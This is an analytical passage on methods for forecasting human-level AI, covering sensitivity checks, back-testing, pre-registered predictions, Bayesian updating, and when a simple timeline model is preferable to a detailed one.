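A sensitivity check takes the least work. The table for the toy case changes one input at a time, but several could be wrong at once. The chance of success within ten years is 51 percent with the less favourable value of each probability and six years of gradual progress, and 97 percent with the more favourable values and one year of gradual progress. If the inputs may be correlated to an unknown degree, best and worst cases like these show whether the correlation matters enough to model.

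A modeller could back-test the model by using only the data available at the end of 2019 to forecast the dates of later milestones, then comparing those forecasts with what happened. Hindsight can bias this test, because anyone building a model today knows that the Transformer could be scaled up and that training in step-by-step reasoning worked. Taking the milestones from lists that people wrote at the time, including goals that AI then missed, would reduce the bias.

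The results would still be limited evidence. Suppose a detailed model gives each of twenty milestones an 81 percent chance, a simple model gives each a 60 percent chance, and sixteen of them happen. That result is about six times as likely under the detailed model, which is useful but far from decisive. AI milestones also often depend on the same advance, so twenty of them may amount to only a few independent tests.

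Predictions recorded in advance avoid the problem of hindsight. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which forecasters predicted that the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, would be 12.7 percent by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3 percent. For MMLU, they expected a rise from 44 to 57.1 percent, but the result was 67.5 percent. The forecasters underestimated progress on both tests, but the errors don't show why. With separate predictions for spending, efficiency and new methods, researchers could have found the faulty assumption.

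This kind of test can also change the forecast before human-level AI arrives. Suppose developers increase training compute tenfold and researchers watch for a plateau on unfamiliar reasoning tasks. If a plateau has a 70 percent chance when an idea is missing and 20 percent otherwise, seeing one raises the chance of a missing idea from 40 to 70 percent. The chance of success within ten years in the toy case then falls from 81 to 67 percent. If there is no plateau, it rises to 90 percent. The modeller needs to write down the 70 and 20 percent before seeing the result, or it will be too easy to explain the result away.

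No forecast of human-level AI has yet reached its predicted date, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that skill at predicting test scores may not extend to predicting human-level AI. It also finds that independent researchers have rarely tried to reproduce influential forecasting models or check their code for errors. One exception is titotal's examination of the AI 2027 forecast.

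### The case for keeping the simple assumption

The toy case produces 81 percent from three invented numbers. Each input added in a larger model is another number its maker may have to guess, and the final percentage doesn't show which inputs were measured and which were guessed. A model with many adjustable inputs can also fit a short history perfectly and still forecast badly. An advantage of MTAIR's assumption is that readers can easily see how crude it is.

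Detail can also make a model harder to build. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* describes a team that began by building directly in modelling software and reached many dead ends, often because it had made very detailed parts that would not connect. The team made progress after writing short, plain-English accounts of how causes led to effects.

But a simple model still relies on guesses. Leaving out the possibility that ideas are missing amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which few people would defend. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that work on catastrophic AI risk usually leaves such uncertainty implicit in a narrative or a set of scenarios. Readers then can't tell which assumption they disagree with. An explicit estimate of 40 percent may be bad, but a critic can replace it and recalculate.

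The easy-or-hard assumption is reasonable when software is a small part of a larger model and a better estimate wouldn't change the conclusion. MTAIR was in roughly this position with its hybrid path, since the team was mapping a very large debate and had no data on hybrid software. The assumption is also adequate for a first comparison of paths, as long as nobody treats the result as a predicted date.

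The fuller model is worth the effort when a decision depends on timing, or when new evidence bears on only one part of the problem. A government that needs safety rules in force before human-level AI arrives should care whether the chance of success within three years is 60 percent or 20 percent, and that may depend almost entirely on whether a necessary idea is still missing. AI's growing role in research is another reason to use the fuller model now, because research input can rise quickly even if the steps get no easier.

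A forecaster can start with a model as simple as the toy case and add a part only if it changes the forecast and there is evidence about it. By that standard, separating missing ideas from gradual progress is worthwhile straight away. Splitting the missing ideas into ten named discoveries, each with its own probability, would probably have to wait until experts could agree on what those discoveries were.
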